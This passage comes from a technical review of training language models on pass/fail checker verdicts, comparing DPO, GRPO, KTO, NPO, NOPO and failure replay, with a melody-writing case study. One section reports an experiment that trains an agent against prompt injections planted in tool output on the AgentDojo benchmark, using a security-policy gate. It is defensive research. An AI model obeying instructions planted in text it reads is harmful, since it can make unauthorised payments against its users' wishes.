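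When a checker returns several scores, the rule that combines them determines which outputs form pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compared pairs ranked with a hard gate and pairs ranked by the sum of the scores, using 4,000 pairs and the same base model for each. The policy trained on the gated pairs hit the target in 31.1% of single attempts, compared with 13.4% for the policy trained on the summed pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nearly all outputs had the right format, so the two rankings carried almost the same information and the policies did equally well.

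Kim and colleagues varied the gap between the two outputs in each pair, measured by the share of constraints each met. Pairs with a large gap generally worked better than pairs with a small one, and a mixture was often best. The gap mattered more than the absolute quality of the preferred output. Training on moderately difficult prompts led to better results than training on very hard ones, even on hard tests.

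Making the two texts identical except for the violation can cause displacement, even though it keeps other differences from influencing training. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, made failing examples by inserting a typical error into a correct tool call, so the two calls differed by only a few tokens. DPO's gradient almost vanished, and the correct calls lost probability along with the wrong ones.

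Kim and colleagues had better results with outputs that shared only their beginning. They used tree search to write two continuations of the same partial text, which gave small but consistent gains over independently written outputs. The shared opening has the same probability in both outputs, so it cancels out of the margin and DPO does not directly raise or lower its probability. Identical words after the first difference no longer cancel, because they follow different text. This may explain why a shared opening helped while near-duplicates did harm.

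### Pairs from a policy gate

Yu's experiment, in which DPO reduced violations far more than filtering did, also tested how much the choice of failing output matters. The attacks were instructions planted in text that the agent reads, and they came from AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel and office tools. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each of the three areas, and a compiler based on a language model turned the policies into ten rules. One rule blocks payments to anyone who is neither named by the user nor in the account history. The gate applies these rules and records where each piece of text came from, so that text returned by a tool never counts as the user's own words.

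The training had four steps:

1. Qwen3-8B attempted the training tasks repeatedly, with and without attacks, which gave 2,351 scored runs.
2. The gate replayed each run and marked every call that the policy forbids.
3. Yu fine-tuned the model on 158 runs that completed the task without a violation.
4. DPO continued from there for one pass, with β = 0.1 and a supervised term of weight 0.3. The passing side of each pair was a compliant, completed run. The failing side was a run on the same task that contained a forbidden call, cut off just after the turn in which the first such call occurred.

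For comparison, Yu chose the failing runs in three other ways. One control used only failed runs without a violation, another used any failed runs regardless of the gate's result, and a third used runs that the benchmark labeled as successful attacks. Yu cut all of these at a random turn. The passing runs, the starting model and the training settings were the same throughout. The test covered 23 user tasks kept out of training, but the attackers' goals were the same as in training.

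| Training | Pairs | Failing runs with a violation (%) | Test runs with a violation (%) | Successful attacks (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 37.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Fine-tuning on compliant successes | – | – | 28.8 ± 2.0 | 5.5 | 40.2 |
| + DPO, violation-free failures | 73 | 0 | 31.9 ± 0.9 | 6.5 | 41.0 |
| + DPO, any failures | 93 | 55 | 20.2 ± 2.8 | 1.2 | 45.1 |
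| + DPO, successful attacks | 113 | 54 | 22.0 | 0.4 | 40.2 |
| + DPO, failures chosen by the gate | 113 | 100 | 10.3 ± 0.9 | 0.5 | 39.9 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds. Yu trained the version with successful attacks only once.

DPO on violation-free failures did not reduce violations below the level fine-tuning had reached. Fewer violations remained after training when more of the failing runs contained one. The number of pairs does not explain the gap, because training on only 73 of the gate's pairs left violations in 6.2% of test runs. The mix of tasks might contribute, since the violation-free control had 6 banking pairs and the gate-chosen set had 30.

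The gate also measured the violations in the test, which favours the model trained on its verdicts. The rate of successful attacks is a more independent measure. It was 0.5% with the gate's pairs, 0.4% with pairs chosen by the attack label, and 6.5% with violation-free failures. The gate's advantage over the attack label is therefore in reducing forbidden calls that break the policy without completing an attack.

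The three seeds changed only the starting values of the trained weights and the order of the data, so the small standard deviations understate the uncertainty. Yu also resampled the test tasks, using only the cases that every version completed without a technical error. In these cases, the share of runs with a violation was 26.6 percentage points lower for the model trained on the gate's pairs than for the violation-free control (95% interval 11.0 to 44.9). The model trained on the gate's pairs clearly did better, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

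The gate also identifies the call at which a run went wrong. To test whether this helps, Yu kept the gate-chosen failures but cut them at a random turn. The share of test runs with a violation rose from 6.1% to 13.0% on the common cases. The difference of 6.9 points has a 95% interval from 0.0 to 17.3 and comes from one training run, so the evidence for cutting at the forbidden call is weak. Cutting there could plausibly help because it removes later actions that had nothing to do with the violation. Choosing the right runs seems to matter more, since training on the gate's failures led to fewer violations than any of the three alternatives, even with random cuts.

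In single training runs, just 28 pairs reduced the violation rate from 29.5% to 17.3%, and 56 pairs reduced it to 11.8%. With an attack wording not used in training, the rate fell from 37.7% to 11.0%. When Yu left the office tasks out of training, the rate on them still fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. On a second model, Qwen3-4B, the violation rate fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 48.6% to 38.0%. Part of the improvement came from avoiding permitted actions as well as forbidden ones, and a few of the gate's rules blocked legitimate requests.

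### DPO and GRPO on the same checks

A developer could also use the checker's verdicts as rewards, as in GRPO. Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two methods on the same prompts with the same checkers. For each of 31,751 prompts, they paired an output that met every constraint with an output that violated at least one. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model from two starting points, one after supervised fine-tuning and the other after an additional round of general DPO.

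| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | 76.89 | 85.77 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | IFEval | 79.67 | 89.65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored higher in all four comparisons. It led by 9 to 10 points on IFEval, whose constraint types were also in the training data, but by only 1.3 to 3.4 points on IFBench, whose constraint types were not.

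The GRPO and DPO runs differed in their training data as well as their algorithm. GRPO trained on 16 new outputs per prompt from the policy itself, whereas DPO trained on one fixed pair per prompt, written by other models. The outputs that met every constraint also came mostly from easy prompts, with 54% from prompts that had one constraint and 2% from prompts that had five.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) separates the effect of training on fresh outputs from the effect of the algorithm. DPO on pairs sampled from the current policy performed about as well as GRPO, and both did much better than DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Updating the sampling model only occasionally gave nearly the same result. Much of GRPO's lead in the test by Pyatkin and colleagues may therefore come from training on fresh outputs.

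Fixed pairs can still be the better choice when computing time is limited. *Aletheia* (2026) compared methods for training models to judge code. DPO on a fixed set came close to the best performance with a fifth of the computing time of fully online training. GRPO had the best average results and kept a narrow lead in some of the harder tests. DPO did poorly with the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), which often gave answers that the evaluation program could not read. Online training without the failing outputs did worse than DPO and saved little computing time, which agrees with Yu's finding that filtering alone achieved less than pairs. Yu did not try online training, so it is unknown whether it would remove more of the remaining violations.

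## Learning from failures that have no passing counterpart

DPO needs a passing output to build a pair, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every output fails. If each sample passes with probability p, independently of the others, all k samples fail with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ

If each sampled response independently passes the checks with probability p, all eight samples for a prompt fail about 6% of the time when p = 0.3 and 66% of the time when p = 0.05. A prompt with no passing response can't supply a pair of passing and failing responses, so training only on pairs discards mostly the hardest prompts, on which the model has the most to learn.

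An average pass rate can hide how many prompts have no passing samples. A policy that passes 30% of the time overall might pass 60% of the time on half of its prompts and never on the other half, which would then yield no pairs. Prompts with many constraints are especially likely to have no passing samples. If a model meets each constraint 70% of the time, independently of the others, it meets five at once 17% of the time and ten at once 3% of the time. All eight samples then fail on 23% of the five-constraint prompts and 80% of the ten-constraint ones.

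Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per problem. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, they report that nearly 45% of groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35% at the end. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to log the share of groups in which every sample gets the same result, starting from the first step, because learning can stop while the other measurements look fine.

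Drawing more samples helps only if the policy sometimes passes. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to enter a three-colour passcode. When the code was green-blue-red, 60% of the model's first samples were correct, and the success rate reached 100% within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, groups of 256 samples contained no success, and the rate stayed at zero. A person could have found the code by crossing off each failed combination, but GRPO doesn't record which combinations have failed.

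### KTO needs some passes, but not for the same prompt

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) does not require the passing and failing outputs to answer the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The loss on a single output is

λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] if the output is desirable

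λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] if the output is undesirable

Here r is the output's log-ratio, σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and z₀ is the reference point. Outputs that pass the checker count as desirable, and those that fail count as undesirable.

The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Computing it exactly would require many new samples, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with outputs written for other prompts in the same batch, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. If an update raises the probability of desirable outputs only by moving the whole policy away from the reference policy, z₀ also rises and the loss does not improve.

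The weights λ_D and λ_U set how heavily desirable and undesirable outputs count. For n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5. They add that a lower ratio may work better when avoiding bad outputs matters most, as it could for a rule that forbids a payment.

To test KTO on unbalanced data, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable outputs in a preference dataset and trained Llama-7B on the rest. When there was one desirable output for every ten undesirable ones, they weighted desirable outputs at λ_D = 13.33 and undesirable outputs at λ_U = 1. The model still matched or beat one trained with DPO. Most of the undesirable outputs no longer had a preferred counterpart, so KTO can learn from unpaired failures.

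The test still included one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, so it does not cover training on failures alone. The weighting rule has no solution in that case, because λ_D n_D is zero whatever the weight. The data also came from preferences, where an undesirable output is only the less preferred of two and may be acceptable. A checker's fail is usually stronger evidence that an output is bad, so the result may not carry over exactly.

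### How NPO's push fades

Negative preference optimization (NPO) needs no desirable outputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived its loss by leaving the passing output out of DPO:

L = (2/β) · log(1 + (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)

They designed it for unlearning, which makes a trained model forget particular texts. An older method, gradient ascent, lowers a text's log-probability with the same weight at every step. NPO multiplies that weight by

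W = 2 π_θ(y | x)^β / (π_θ(y | x)^β + π_ref(y | x)^β)

W is 1 at the start, when the two policies are the same, and approaches 0 as the output becomes much less likely than it was under the reference policy. KTO's downward push on a failing output also fades, but in a different pattern. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, the pushes compare as follows, each measured against its own strength at the start:

| Log-ratio of the failing output | Gradient ascent | NPO | KTO |
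|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | 1 | 1.91 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| −30 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

For a text of 60 tokens, a log-ratio of −30 means that each token is on average about 61% as likely as before. By then, NPO has almost stopped lowering the text's probability.

The first row shows the main difference between the two losses. When training has made a failing output more likely, NPO lowers its probability more strongly, whereas KTO has almost no effect on it. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that ignoring extreme examples protects KTO from wrong labels but can also keep it from learning hard examples. NPO seems the better fit when the checker's fail labels are reliable.

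Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. Gradient ascent soon destroyed the model's general ability and left it writing gibberish. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only the NPO variants made the model resemble one that had never seen them. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors did so while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified setting, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

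In unlearning, a fluent but wrong answer about an author the model was trained to forget counts as a success. Constraint training has a stricter standard, because the model has to replace the violation with an output that passes the checks.

### Where the removed probability goes

A failing output shows the model what to avoid but not what to write instead. Leaving the kettle aside, suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs:

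- A, a violation, with probability 0.7
- B, another violation, with probability 0.2
- C, a compliant output, with probability 0.1

A model computes these probabilities from scores called logits. If training lowers only A's logit until A has probability 0.1, B and C keep their ratio of two to one. B rises to 0.6 and C to 0.3, so the share of violations falls only from 90% to 70%.

An actual training step also changes the other logits. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia et al., 2025) shows that penalizing a sampled token raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If A, B and C are single tokens, B's logit therefore rises twice as fast as C's at first. Repeating small steps against A until its probability is 0.1 leaves B at about 0.75 and C at about 0.15, so 85% of the outputs are still violations.

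Sampling new outputs from the updated policy corrects this. B is now the most common output, so the checker fails it often and training lowers its probability too. Averaged over everything the policy might write, penalizing failures has the same effect as rewarding passes, because the probabilities of failing and passing add up to 1. At the start of the example, the standard policy-gradient update changes A's logit by −0.07, B's by −0.02 and C's by +0.09 on average, whether it penalizes A and B or rewards C. A stored set of failures can't correct the problem in this way, because it doesn't contain the new violations that training has made more common.

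KTO can use passing outputs from other prompts, but these solve only part of the problem. The model has a separate probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, so a pass on an easy prompt does not determine where the probability goes on a hard one. It can help only through the parameters that the prompts share.

### Penalizing fresh failures

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight solutions per problem. One version learned only from the incorrect solutions and another only from the correct ones. The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among k samples:

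| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Both, with correct solutions weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 |

Training on failures alone nearly matched GRPO on a single attempt and kept the variety that helps over many attempts. Training on successes alone concentrated probability on the solutions the model had sampled, so it lost the ability to solve problems that it could previously solve in other ways. The two versions have the same average effect in theory, but they differ in practice because each update uses only a few samples.

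The starting model already solved 63% of the problems on its first try, so when training steered it away from a wrong answer, the next most likely answer was often right. In the example, this means C started out large. A model that almost always breaks a rule assigns much less probability to answers that follow it, and Zhu and colleagues themselves recommend their weighted method for models with strong prior knowledge.

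Fixed penalties can also destabilize training. Nan, Chen and colleagues (*NGRPO*, 2025) gave failures an advantage of −1 and successes an advantage of 0.1. In one run, the number of fully solved problems dropped sharply and incorrect answers multiplied. The researchers attribute this to groups in which every answer was wrong. GRPO gives these groups no weight, but a fixed penalty discourages all of their outputs at once.

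### Negative-only policy optimization, step by step

Xu and colleagues designed negative-only policy optimization (NOPO) for checkers whose fails are reliable but whose passes are not. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The current policy writes G outputs (16 in the experiments).
2. The checker returns a verdict on each, and c is the number of passes.
3. The group receives the weight (c / G)^γ, where γ is normally 1.
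4. Training applies the NPO loss to the failing outputs, multiplies it by the group's weight and divides the sum by G. The loss has no term for the passing outputs.

One of the four texts in the kettle group passes, so the three failing texts each get a weight of 0.25. If the passing text were actually about a toaster, GRPO would reward it directly, but NOPO would use it only as evidence that the policy can produce something the checker accepts.

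When all the outputs fail, c is zero and the group has no effect, so NOPO, like pair-only training, makes no use of these failures. Xu and colleagues argue that training against such a group gives the policy no useful direction, and that the policy may produce new failures, which training then suppresses in turn. With γ = 1, a group's total weight is highest when half its outputs fail. A group with 80% failures gets the same total weight as one with 20%, whereas plain NPO gives the 80% group four times as much as the 20% group.

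The researchers trained on the public tests, puzzle format checks and self-checks described earlier, then graded the outputs with full tests or correct answers. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the results were:

| Training | Pass@16, Qwen3-4B (%) | Pass@16, Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.85 | 44.94 |
| GRPO | 48.93 | 48.27 |
| Failures, plus passes weighted 0.1 | 50.69 | 48.84 |
| NPO without group weights | – | 49.35 |
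| NOPO | 52.86 | 52.13 |

NOPO had the best score in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. On the 8B model, plain NPO gained 1.1 points over GRPO and the group weights added another 2.8, so the weights account for most of the improvement. The weights remove the all-failed groups and also change the balance among the mixed ones, and the ablation does not separate these two effects. When the 4B model was trained on TACO and evaluated on three other programming benchmarks, γ = 1 averaged 41.4%, compared with 39.6% for both γ = 0.5 and γ = 2.

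The advantage disappears when only one attempt counts. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on two programming benchmarks:

| Training | CodeContests, pass@1 (%) | CodeContests, pass@512 (%) | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 (%) | LiveCodeBench, pass@512 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.04 | 51.05 | 26.03 | 42.29 |
| GRPO | 37.23 | 48.54 | 29.40 | 41.71 |
| NOPO | 26.87 | 66.95 | 25.33 | 50.86 |

GRPO is clearly better on the first attempt, and on LiveCodeBench NOPO falls slightly below the untrained model. NOPO overtakes GRPO by the eighth attempt on CodeContests and the fourth on LiveCodeBench. A team that publishes the model's first output would therefore do better with GRPO. The extra correct programs NOPO finds over repeated attempts help only a developer who can generate many candidates and recognize a correct one, and recognizing one is difficult with the kind of partial checker NOPO is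 meant for.

For the main comparison, Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, although training used only the partial checks. The gains carried over to new problems. After training on CodeContests, the 4B model averaged 29.5% on three other programming benchmarks, compared with 23.3% after GRPO and 23.7% without training. Long training on failures can make the model's choices increasingly random. The researchers evaluated the last version saved before this began, so a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps may get worse results.

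NOPO was weakest on OlympiadBench, where the model checked its own solutions and flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. If 8 of 16 solutions are wrong, this check flags about one, leaving very little to learn from. NOPO beat GRPO there by 0.9 points with the 4B model and lost by 0.5 with the 8B model. On the other benchmarks, where the checkers caught at least a third of the wrong outputs, its lead ranged from 3.0 to 6.7 points. NOPO seems to depend more on the checker catching many errors than on its passes being reliable.

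### Learning from groups in which everything fails

Nan and colleagues try to use the groups that NOPO drops by adding an imaginary output with the highest possible reward before computing GRPO's advantages. If all G real outputs in a group fail, each gets an advantage of −1/√G, or −0.5 for four kettle texts. They also limit decreases in probability more tightly than increases in each update.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method raised pass@1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 10.0% with GRPO to 10.9%, and pass@256 from 53.3% to 60.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the pass@256 gain is two problems. The method also changes the advantages in mixed groups, so it is hard to tell how much the all-failed groups contributed.

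An equal penalty still does not distinguish one failure from another. Feng and colleagues penalize a wrong answer more when the model was more confident in it, measuring confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Suppose the four kettle texts all fail and have confidences of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The method gives them rewards of −0.25, −0.15, −0.11 and −0.11, then subtracts the mean to get advantages of −0.09, +0.01, +0.04 and +0.04. Training multiplies these advantages by 0.25 because confidence is a weaker signal than correctness.

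The two least confident failures become more likely, even though the checker rejected both. This encourages the model to try less familiar answers, which is reasonable when one of them may be correct. The method raised pass@1 on the MATH benchmark from 54.1% to 56.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 67.1% to 68.6% for Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over two runs. But making any known violation more likely is harder to justify for a rule such as a ban on certain payments.

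Information beyond the pass/fail verdict can give training a better direction. For agents working through long tasks, *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) separates failed attempts by how much new ground each explored. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) shows a teacher model what went wrong in the failed attempts and trains the policy on the teacher's guidance. In one group of eight, four attempts used up their text allowance without running code, a specific mistake that a pass/fail reward cannot capture.

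*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) instead tries to get a pass by sampling again with a written rationale as guidance. If the policy passes 5% of the time, four more unguided attempts have a 19% chance of producing at least one pass. If guidance raises the pass rate to 40%, that chance rises to 87%. The model must still learn to pass without the guidance.

Constraint checkers allow another approach, because they show which parts of an instruction an output has satisfied. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, delete the unmet constraints from the prompt and train on the same output as a success. For example, kettle text B names the price but fails the original instruction because its 63 words exceed the word limit. It still correctly answers "describe our kettle and name the price". Training penalizes B under the first prompt and rewards it under the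 second, so the model can learn that the word limit made the difference.

The method samples six outputs per prompt and replays two of the failures. Early in training it favours outputs in which the model's choices were uncertain, and later it favours those that met more of the constraints. The researchers compared it with reinforcement learning on an all-or-nothing reward and on a fractional one. The scores below are percentages of prompts on which the model met every constraint:

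| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | All-or-nothing reward | Fractional reward | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFBench | 23.8 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFBench | 26.2 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | IFBench | 29.9 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 40.5 |

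Replay scored highest in every row, with the smallest lead where the model was already strong. Choosing the failures at random reduced the gain. For example, Llama-3.2-3B scored 79.9% on IFEval with random selection, barely above its score with the fractional reward.

Replay gives the model a positive example even when every original output failed, which neither NPO nor NOPO can do. But it also relies on passes, treating any output that meets the remaining constraints as correct. If kettle text B described a toaster, the checker would still accept it under the shortened prompt, and training would reward it. Replay therefore suits rules that together cover most of what the developer wants, while NOPO is safer when the rules cover little of it.

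## Training on pairs first and unpaired failures second

Running a checker over several outputs per prompt usually produces both pairs and unpaired failures. Meng and colleagues, whose melody rules include the repetition limit discussed earlier, trained their model on the pairs with DPO and then on the unpaired failures with a loss they call KTO.

### Five rules for a melody

The model receives a line of lyrics and writes the notes to sing it on. Each note is a triple (l, p, d), where l is a syllable, p a pitch and d a duration in milliseconds. Pitches follow the MIDI standard, in which middle C is 60 and each semitone adds 1. A dash in place of the syllable means that the previous syllable continues. A melody of n notes passes if it meets five rules:

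1. **Format.** A program can parse the output into triples.
2. **Lyrics.** The syllables, leaving out dashes, add up to the words of the input line.
3. **Repetition.** The share of neighbouring notes with the same pitch is at most τ: Σ 1[pᵢ = pᵢ₊₁] / (n − 1) ≤ τ. The sum runs from i = 1 to n − 1, and 1[·] is 1 when the two pitches are equal and 0 otherwise.
4. **Duration.** Every note satisfies d_min ≤ dᵢ ≤ d_max, and the last note has a separate, longer range.
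5. **Register.** Every pitch satisfies p_min ≤ pᵢ ≤ p_max, for example from 60 to 84.

Meng and colleagues give no values for τ or the duration limits. Suppose that τ is 0.5, that notes may last from 100 to 2,000 milliseconds, and that the last note must last at least 500. For the line "The kettle sings tonight", the model might write:

| Syllable | the | ket | tle | sings | to | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
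| Pitch | 60 | 60 | 60 | 62 | 57 | 60 |
| Duration (ms) | 300 | 300 | 300 | 600 | 300 | 300 |

The output parses, and its syllables together form the line. Two of the five neighbouring pairs repeat a pitch, a share of 0.4, so the melody meets the repetition rule. But it fails because the last note, on "night", is too short and the note on "to" is three semitones below middle C. Raising the low note to pitch 64 and holding "night" for 900 milliseconds would make the melody pass. The two versions would form a preference pair. If every candidate for this line broke at least one rule, the failures would go into the unpaired set.

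### The training and its results

Meng and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 800,000 Chinese and 500,000 English lines with their melodies. The fine-tuned model then wrote several melodies for each of 20,000 new lyrics. About 90% of the resulting data were pairs and 10% were unpaired failures. Both preference stages used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. According to the published formulas, both also used the fine-tuned model as the reference policy.

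The researchers compared the full schedule with each stage alone on 500 English and 500 Chinese test lines. They measured how closely the melodies resembled human-written ones for the same lyrics. Pitch similarity and duration similarity compare how often each pitch or duration occurs, and melody distance compares the rise and fall of the tune after aligning the two versions in time.

| Training | English pitch similarity (%) | Chinese pitch similarity (%) | English duration similarity (%) | Chinese duration similarity (%) | English melody distance | Chinese melody distance |
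|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 30.42 | 27.00 | 36.46 | 40.02 | 2.95 | 3.12 |
| + DPO | 31.22 | 30.83 | 37.25 | 40.98 | 2.77 | 2.87 |
| + KTO | 31.62 | 28.64 | 37.96 | 40.53 | 2.77 | 3.10 |
| + DPO, then KTO | 32.37 | 33.94 | 37.11 | 43.44 | 2.63 | 2.58 |

A lower melody distance is better. The full schedule has the best result on five of the six measures. On English duration similarity, it comes third, behind each stage used alone.

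Meng and colleagues describe the two stages as synergistic, but only the Chinese results show this. In Chinese, DPO alone raised pitch similarity by 3.8 points and KTO alone by 1.6, while the two together raised it by 6.9. In English, the separate gains of 0.8 and 1.2 points add up to about the combined gain of 1.95. The table gives one figure per version, without repeated runs or error margins, so the difference between the languages may be due to chance.

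None of these measures counts broken rules, and a melody can satisfy all five rules and still differ from the one a person wrote. Meng and colleagues separately counted violations on other lyrics, and the full schedule had the fewest in every category. They show the counts only in a bar chart, so it is hard to judge the size of the improvement.

In the listening test, ten volunteers with musical backgrounds rated twenty synthesized clips from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 3.50, the full schedule 3.42, and five other systems between 2.92 and 3.26. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.10 with twenty clips per system, or about 0.26 if the seven sets of melodies shared the twenty clips. Either way, the gap of 0.08 between the full schedule and the originals is too small to mean much. The test also left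 out the versions trained with only fine-tuning, DPO or KTO, so it provides no evidence about the effect of the schedule.

### The loss in the second stage

For a failing melody, let r be its log-ratio, log(π_θ / π_ref). The published loss for the second stage is

L = log(1 − σ(βr))

Minimizing this loss would make violations more likely:

1. Because σ(βr) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βr)), the term 1 − σ(βr) equals 1 / (1 + e^(βr)).
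2. The loss is therefore −log(1 + e^(βr)).
3. Its slope with respect to r is −β · σ(βr), which is always negative, so the loss falls as r rises.

With β = 0.1, the loss is −0.31 for a melody with a log-ratio of −10 and −1.31 for one with a log-ratio of +10. A minus sign is almost certainly missing from the formula, because the model trained with this stage broke the rules less often. Restoring it gives

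L = log(1 + e^(βr)) = log(1 + (π_θ / π_ref)^β)

This is the NPO loss without its constant factor of 2/β, which is 20 here. Omitting the factor does not change how strongly the loss pushes against one failure relative to another. It would shrink the steps in plain gradient descent, but Meng and colleagues used Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the omission should have had little effect.

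KTO's loss for an undesirable output is λ_U · σ(β(r − z₀)). The corrected melody formula omits the reference point z₀ and adds a logarithm. The logarithm makes the gradient largest for violations that have become much more likely, where KTO's gradient is close to zero. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts* (Vo, Nguyen and Ha, 2026) keeps the reference point in its version of KTO. The melody model's code may differ from the published formula in more than the sign, so the experiment may have used either KTO's loss or the corrected formula.

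### What the comparison leaves open

The results support training on unpaired failures after DPO, at least for Chinese lyrics. They don't show that the order caused the gain. The full schedule used more data and longer training than DPO alone, either of which could explain part of the improvement. Meng and colleagues did not reverse the stages, train on both sets at once or sample new melodies between the stages.

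A fair test of the training order would use the same data and number of updates in each version. It would also report the pass rate separately for lyrics on which the original model never passed. The second stage is meant to help most on these lyrics, but they make up only about a tenth of the data, so an average over all lyrics could hide a success or failure on them.

### The argument for starting with pairs

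Meng and colleagues give a brief reason for their order: pairs refine the model's preferences, and the unpaired failures then discourage common errors. A fuller version of the argument rests on four premises:

1. Prompts on which everything failed contain errors that the pairs do not cover well enough.
2. DPO makes compliant outputs more likely on those prompts too, although it never trains on them.
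3. When training penalizes a failure, most of the lost probability goes to outputs that are already likely.
4. The second stage does not undo what DPO taught.

If all four hold, DPO should come first, so that compliant outputs are likely enough to gain from the second stage. In the earlier example, violation A had a probability of 0.7, violation B had 0.2, and the compliant output C had 0.1. Lowering A to 0.1 in small steps still left 85% of the outputs in violation.

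Now suppose that DPO on other prompts has first changed the probabilities to 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C. The same steps against A then leave B at about 0.08 and C at about 0.82, so 18% of the outputs are violations. In the reverse order, the steps against A leave B at 0.75 and C at 0.15. If DPO then multiplies the odds between outputs by the same factors as before, C ends at 0.57 and 43% of the outputs are violations.

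The third premise follows from the analysis by Zhu and colleagues described earlier. The fourth also has some support, since five of the six measures improved after the second stage and English duration similarity fell by only 0.14 points. For the first premise, Meng and colleagues suggest that implausible note lengths make up much of the unpaired data, but they don't compare these errors with those in the pairs.

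The second premise is the weakest. Lyrics on which every melody failed are probably harder than the rest, perhaps because they are longer or have unusual rhythms. DPO may teach the model to avoid low notes on easy lyrics without helping it on hard ones. The drop in violations on new lyrics shows that DPO generalizes somewhat, but the chart does not separate easy lyrics from hard ones.

### Prompts that another method ignores

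The second stage trains only on prompts for which every response failed. Xu and colleagues' method, NOPO, gives these prompts zero weight, because a group with no passing response does not show where the probability removed from the failures should go. Their results support leaving these prompts out. On Qwen3-8B, NOPO scored 1.2 to 4.4 points higher on all five benchmarks than plain NPO, which keeps them.

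In defense of the melody schedule, plain NPO still improved on the untrained model on all five benchmarks and beat GRPO on four, so training on all-failed groups was useful, though not the best option. Part of NOPO's lead may also come from how it weights the mixed groups.

Another reply is that the cycle Xu and colleagues warn of, where suppressing one failure produces another, depends on sampling new outputs throughout training. Training on a stored set of failures can't start this cycle because new failures never enter the set, but for the same reason it can't correct new failures either.

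The strongest reply is that DPO comes first. A lyric that had no passing melodies before DPO may have several afterwards, and the probability removed from failures can then go to those. A developer could check this by sampling from the model again after DPO. If a lyric's pass rate is now 30%, eight new melodies will usually include at least one pass. NOPO would then give that lyric a positive weight, and any group with both passes and failures would also yield pairs for DPO.

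### Stale negatives

Meng and colleagues sampled all the failures from the fine-tuned model before DPO changed it, so by the second stage the failures show an earlier version's errors. Suppose the fine-tuned model often ended a certain line on a note that was too short, and DPO largely fixed this but left many melodies below middle C. The stored failures would mostly teach the model to avoid short endings, while its current problem is low notes.

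Stale failures can also do damage. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) analyses the simplest policy-gradient method, in which each output earns a reward of +1 or −1. When an older policy μ supplied the outputs, training on the failures maximizes

−Σ μ(y) · log π(y), summed over failing outputs y

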